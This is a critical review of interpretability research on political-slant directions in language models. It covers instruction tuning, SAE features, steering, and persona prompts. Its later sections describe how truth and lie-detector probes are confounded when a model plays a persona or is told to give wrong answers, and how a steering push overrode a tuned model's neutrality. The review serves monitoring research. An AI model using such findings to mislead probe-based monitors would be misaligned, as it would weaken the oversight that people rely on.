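A direction is a list of numbers, so a researcher can apply it to another model, or to the same model under another prompt, but the result may no longer measure slant. Suppose a researcher fits a probe in a tuned model, where slant lies along (1, 0). In the base model, slant lies along (0.6, 0.8) and formality lies along (1, 0). A text with a slant of 1 and a formality of 2 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8) in the base model. The probe gives it a score of 2.6, of which 2 comes from formality and 0.6 from slant.

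Two studies from 2026, both mainly of Llama 3.1 8B, examine how instruction tuning and personas change political directions. Tam applied the same partisan direction to the model before and after instruction tuning. Kozlowski and colleagues told the tuned model to answer as a liberal or a conservative.

### Partisan scores before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam projected both versions' activations for the 84 prompts onto the direction fitted to congressional tweets at layer 18 of the tuned model.

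| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base model's highest score came from "The Heritage Foundation promotes", about a conservative think tank, and its lowest from "The ACLU fights for", about a civil liberties group. The base model completed both sentences in each organisation's own voice, while the tuned model described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions.

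Tuning reduced the spread of the partisan signal, with the standard deviation falling by about 70%. The change in range exaggerates this reduction because the Heritage Foundation prompt is nearly five standard deviations above the base model's average. Tam concludes that tuning compressed the signal towards the centre, but the average moved away from zero.

It is less clear whether the spread that shrank was partisan. Tam warns in a footnote that the base model's scores shouldn't be interpreted as partisan, because the probe came from the tuned model. The base model's wide spread could therefore reflect topic or style as well as slant. Fitting a second probe to the base model's activations for the same tweets would settle this. Without one, it is hard to assess the claim that tuning left the base model's partisan structure intact. Tam also attributes the change to reinforcement learning from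 human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers guide the training, but the comparison covers every stage of tuning.

Tam then looked at the five SAE features at layer 18 with clear partisan themes, such as attacks on the administration and progressive advocacy. In the tuned model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts, but they were seldom active in the base model either. Tam mentions seven cases out of a possible 420. One feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and another on six prompts, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

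The change in the other features is larger. Across all the prompts, the base model used 706 different features and the tuned model used 244. On average, the two versions shared 18 of their 64 active features on a prompt.

### Where the average score of 0.169 comes from

To find out why the tuned model's average score was higher than that of Republican tweets even though its answers were neutral, Tam used the SAE to split each activation into the constant vector b, the active features and the reconstruction error. Projecting each part onto the partisan direction ω gives

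h·ω = b·ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + error·ω

where zᵢ is a feature's strength and dᵢ its direction. Averaged over the 84 prompts, this is

0.114 + 0.041 + 0.013 ≈ 0.169

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. The constant accounts for 68% of the total. Tam interprets it as the average position of the SAE's training tweets on the partisan axis. If that's right, most of the 0.169 is an artefact of those tweets.

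However, the constant can't be the average tweet's score, which must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080. If the constant adds 0.114 to every tweet's score, the features and the error together must lower the average by between 0.034 and 0.200. On the 84 prompts, they raise the average by 0.054. The constant is the same for both, so it can't explain why the prompts score higher.

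The constant comes from the tweets the SAE was trained on, and an SAE trained on other texts would probably have a different one. The 68% is therefore a property of this SAE and gives little information about Llama. The explanation for the high score has to be in the features and the error.

Most of the features' contribution came from feature 32143. Its average strength was 1.2 and its dot product with ω was 0.027, so it added about 0.03 to each score. The tweets that activated it most covered subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl, and had numbered points, cited sources and a formal, investigative tone. Republicans wrote 18 of the top 20. Tam concludes that the feature represents a formal style, which tuning encourages and which happened to be more common among Republicans in this data set.

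That is plausible, since the tuned model does write numbered, balanced summaries. But Tam's figure of 79% for this feature's share overstates its importance, because it is a share of the net push after large opposing contributions cancel. About 34 features pushed the average prompt towards the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it the other way by 0.191. The formal-style feature supplied around 14% of the Republican push. Measuring its strength on formal, non-political texts, such as equipment manuals, would test whether the label is right.

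### Did tuning cut the link to the output?

Tam's main claim is that tuning left the partisan directions in place but stopped them from influencing the model's text. To test this, Tam ran a steering experiment on 12 prompts, adding five feature directions and the full partisan direction at layer 18, each at five strengths from −6 to 6. This produced 360 texts from each version of the model.

| Direction added at strength 6 | Change in partisan score |
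|---|---|
| Full partisan direction | +12.00 |
| Attacks on the administration (9036) | +1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy (19268) | −1.28 |
| Formal style (32143) | +0.44 |

The scores changed by the same amount in the base and tuned models, but the texts changed by different amounts. When the first policy feature was added, the base model's text called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the tuned model's text was a neutral description. Tam infers that the tuned model's representation still changes but no longer affects its text.

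Adding a vector changes every activation's projection onto ω by the same amount, so the identical score changes are not evidence about either model. Only the generated texts can show a difference between the models, and the paper includes few of them. Of the three published political examples for the base model, one clearly changes sides. With progressive advocacy added, the base model's answer on abortion began with the same words as it did without steering.

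As in the earlier steering experiment, the pushes were much larger than the differences between real texts. The gap between the average Republican and Democratic tweets is 0.166, and the policy features moved the score eight or nine times as far. The exact ratio is uncertain because the table implies a dot product of 0.073 for the formal-style feature, while the earlier calculation uses 0.027. Even if every change in the table is 2.7 times too large, the policy features still moved the score by about three times that gap. So the experiment shows only that the tuned model resists some large, artificial pushes.

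A more serious problem is that Tam's earlier study did steer the tuned model. Pushing it along the full partisan direction at the same layer turned its text on Medicare for All from praise to attack, which could not have happened if tuning had cut the connection. Tam attributes this to amplification bypassing the safeguards, but if a push can reactivate the connection, tuning only weakened it.

The two results may be compatible because a single feature pushes the model much less than the full direction does. The strongest policy feature moved the partisan score only an eighth as far. The second experiment included the full direction as a control, so the texts it produced could test this explanation, but the paper reports only how the scores changed.

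The format of the prompts may also have differed. In the earlier study, the tuned model's completions resembled web pages, with bylines and podcast blurbs, while those in *The Neutral Mask* read like a chatbot's replies. This suggests only the later study used chat formatting, which wraps a prompt in markers showing who is speaking. If so, the last token before the reply was the same marker for all 84 prompts. The base model's prompts ended in different words, such as "would" and "for". A shared last token makes activations more alike, so it could by itself narrow the range of scores, reduce the number of active features and switch off features learned from tweets.

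Chat formatting affects probes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to statements in chat format. At layer 56 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still had an AUC of 0.92, although all the scores had shifted. At layers 24 to 30, it was no better than chance.

Running both versions of Llama on the 84 prompts, with and without chat formatting, would show whether the formatting or the tuning narrows the scores. The formatting is responsible if the scores narrow only when it is present, and the tuning is responsible if the tuned model's scores are narrow even on bare sentence openings. Steering with the full direction in all four combinations of model and format would show whether the tuned model resists because of its weights or because it is addressed as a chatbot.

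### Does tuning create, keep or hide political signals?

The GPT-2 experiment was partly about this question. The evidence suggests that slant originates in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One sign is the overlap, described earlier, between the best attention heads in Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat.

Pretraining also supplies far more political text than tuning does. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counts political documents in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. These documents are a small share of the data at every stage, but the share is larger in pretraining than in tuning. The pretraining dataset is also much bigger, at 4 terabytes compared with 3 gigabytes for the first stage of tuning. The model is therefore probably trained on over a thousand times as much political text before tuning as during it. Even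 so, a small amount of tuning data can change which parts of its learning a model expresses.

The clearest comparison of directions across tuning concerns truth and refusal, not politics. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used the same pair of Llama models as Tam, but they fitted a separate direction in each version. They then tested whether the base model's direction worked in the tuned model as well as the tuned model's own:

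| Test on the tuned model | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Telling true from false statements about cities | 94.7% correct | 95.9% correct |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

Tuning barely changed the truth direction. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe was at most 2.3 points less accurate than the tuned model's own, and it steered about as well. The refusal direction didn't transfer. Presumably Llama had learned to tell true statements from false ones during pretraining, but learned when to refuse largely during tuning.

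Political slant could resemble either one. A base model can learn from ordinary text to recognise which side a passage favours, so a direction for the slant of what the model reads would probably survive tuning. Tuning targets whether the model takes a side in its replies, and the direction for that may well be new. Tam built the probe from tweets the model had read but, for the 84 prompts, recorded the model as it was about to write, so the study may have mixed the two kinds of direction. Frank's results on censored subjects also suggest treating them separately, because probes recognised those subjects about as well in an American model as in Chinese ones, even though the models differ in when they refuse.

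How much a direction turns also depends on the kind of tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to take on the character of historical figures such as Darwin. After they trained it on 300 questions and answers in character, the best truth direction had an average cosine of 0.82 with the original. After a longer procedure, in which the model also learned from its own descriptions of itself in character, the cosine was 0.40. A probe fitted before such training could give misleading scores afterwards, even if the model still separates true from false statements well.

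Tuning can also add biases. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured bias in four versions of OLMo 3, though not political bias in particular. The measured share was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after the first stage of tuning and 51.5% after the last. What the paper calls deep bias stayed near its pretraining level, and most of the growth was in shallow bias. Political bias may follow the same pattern, with tuning adding response habits while leaving the signal from pretraining in place.

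Tuning most likely keeps most of what a model has learned about slant and changes when that knowledge affects its replies. *The Neutral Mask* is consistent with this, but most of the support comes from other studies. Tuning may also create some of what a partisan probe detects, as the formal-style feature illustrates. A direct test would be to fit a direction in each version of the model, using the same format and the matched left-wing and right-wing statements about the same events, and check how well each direction works in the other version.

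### What a political persona changes

A prompt can change a model's activations without changing its weights. Kozlowski and colleagues instructed models to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican", and compared these conditions with no instruction and with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant. They tested eight tuned models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

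Under each instruction, they asked the model about roughly 9,500 common words, with prompts such as "What does 'lawyer' mean to you?", and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. Each axis is a difference in means, calculated from ten pairs of opposite words.

The researchers rebuilt every axis under each instruction, so the liberal and conservative personas each have their own good–bad axis. This let them compare how concepts relate to one another within each persona.

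Without an instruction, words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes in Llama 3.1 8B were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The assistant instruction produced a weak version of the liberal pattern (0.21).

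Other relations changed less. Under the liberal persona, "collective" had a cosine of 0.29 with "good" and 0.35 with "strong", but under the conservative persona its cosine with both was close to zero. "Hard", as opposed to "soft", had a cosine of 0.39 with "conservative" under the conservative persona and 0.08 under the liberal one.

To see whether different models change in the same way, the researchers subtracted the conservative persona's cosines from the liberal persona's for all 528 pairs of axes. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The researchers also trained simple word embeddings on 69 million tokens each of liberal and conservative text from news sites, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two sets of embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas.

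The match with real partisan text is impressive because the embeddings come from a separate method and separate data, but it may depend heavily on the liberal–conservative axis. That axis changed by far the most, and it is part of 32 of the 528 pairs. If each side rates itself as good, strong and wise, those 32 pairs alone could produce a high correlation. Leaving them out would show how well the models reproduce the rest of each side's outlook.

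The changes may also reflect the reply the model is about to give more than the meaning of the word. The last token of the prompt comes just before the answer, when a model playing a conservative may be about to say something rude about "liberals". That would help explain why averaging over all the tokens halved the changes, and why the changes appear only in the second half of the model's layers.

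The changed relations affect what the model says. The researchers steered along one axis and measured the effect on another for 1,056 combinations, for instance by pushing towards "soft" while the model judged whether a word was good or bad. Where two axes were closer together under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one tended to have a larger effect on the other under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.69). Each push was a third of the activation's length, so smaller, more natural changes might behave differently.

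### When a truth probe follows the persona

The relations among axes changed, but a researcher monitoring a model would normally fit one probe and keep using it without refitting. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this approach with probes for truth and morality. They trained the probes with no persona on uncontroversial examples, such as the genre of a well-known film or lying to a supervisor about being ill. They then applied the same probes to contested claims while the model played a liberal or a conservative.

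The probes mostly stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements. The one exception was a truth probe built from eight SAE features, whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The results for contested claims depended on the persona. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the standard linear probe gave a median probability of being true of 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative persona. The shift was clearest for moral questions. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the probes gave a median probability of being acceptable of 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

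Many conservative claims still counted as untrue under the conservative persona. This matches the model's behaviour, since it rarely denied climate change in either role. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the linear truth probe moved the wrong way on conservative claims.

These results don't show that the model's beliefs change with its persona. With no persona, a tuned model usually affirms true statements, so a probe trained in that setting can't separate a statement's truth from the model's upcoming agreement with it. On uncontroversial facts, a liberal and a conservative persona would both give the true answer, so the probe stays accurate whether it tracks truth or agreement. The two can be distinguished only on claims where the persona changes the answer.

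Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show the same ambiguity outside politics. They fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. After a few examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They then added opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the direction had to separate true from false regardless of which the model was supposed to say. During a conversation in which the model talked about being conscious, even this direction reversed for questions on that subject, while scores for basic science questions stayed the same.

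Other role-play experiments found much smaller shifts. When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, the truth probe still scored the figures' outdated beliefs, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, close to other false statements. It scored false claims that a figure would have endorsed as slightly less false than similar claims the figure would have rejected. Prompting produced this pattern for all 15 characters, but the shift was far too small for the probe to score the endorsed claims as true.

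The results may differ because political claims are contested today while the aether is not, so the model's representation of settled facts may be harder to change. They may also differ because Sturgeon and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the model's reply, where any signal that the model is about to agree should be strongest. Recording activations at both positions for both sets of claims would show whether the type of claim or the token position matters.

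The personas also need a better control. The liberal and conservative instructions have nearly the same wording, so the difference between them can't come from role-play itself. But differences between either persona and no persona could, because the only other baseline was the helpful assistant. An unrelated role, such as a chess coach, would show how much any persona changes the probes' outputs. Telling the model that the *user* is a conservative would test whether the model has to play the role or whether a mention of politics is enough.

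Context can change these readings even without a persona. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that text irrelevant to a sentence's truth still shifted the sentence along truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking a model to judge correctness also changed the directions that probes learned and how well they worked on other tasks.

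### How to reuse a probe

A probe can fail in a new setting because all its scores shift or because it stops ranking texts correctly. A shift is easy to correct. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. For slant, the equivalent is

rescaled score = (s − average left score) / (average right score − average left score)

Rescaled using the averages for Tam's tweets, the tuned model's 0.169 becomes 0.255/0.166, or about 1.5, on a scale where the average Republican tweet is at 1. If left-wing and right-wing sentence openings in the same chat format averaged 0.15 and 0.19, the same 0.169 would become about 0.5, halfway between the two averages. The second pair of averages is invented, but measuring the real ones would take only a few dozen labelled examples.

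Rescaling doesn't fix a probe that ranks texts wrongly, so researchers should also calculate the AUC on labelled texts in the new setting. Those texts should include cases where the persona disagrees with the label, because the probes in the persona study would have passed a check that used only uncontroversial statements.

Better training examples can prevent some of these failures. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer questions as characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier test, true answers came with an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones with the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the harder test, both answers followed the character's prompt. These are the AUCs for four of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B:

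| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Similar statements, plus questions the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes did worse than chance once the prompts were the same. The researchers designed the last probe themselves and trained it partly on examples where the false answer was both the one the model had been told to give and the more likely one. To get those examples right, the probe had to separate truth from obedience and likelihood.

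The same approach should work for slant. A researcher would place each left-wing and right-wing statement under no persona, a liberal persona and a conservative persona, label it by its own slant regardless of persona, and test on a persona left out of training, such as a libertarian. To measure which side the model is playing instead, the researcher would label the same examples by persona. If the two directions were similar, a high score could mean that the model was either reading conservative text or playing a conservative.

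A carefully trained probe can still have other confusions. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. A political probe that passes every check on one model still needs to be tested on each new model.

Lampinen and colleagues found that steering a model along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Steering that moves a model to the political right on a single prompt might therefore have a different effect after the model has played a liberal for ten turns.
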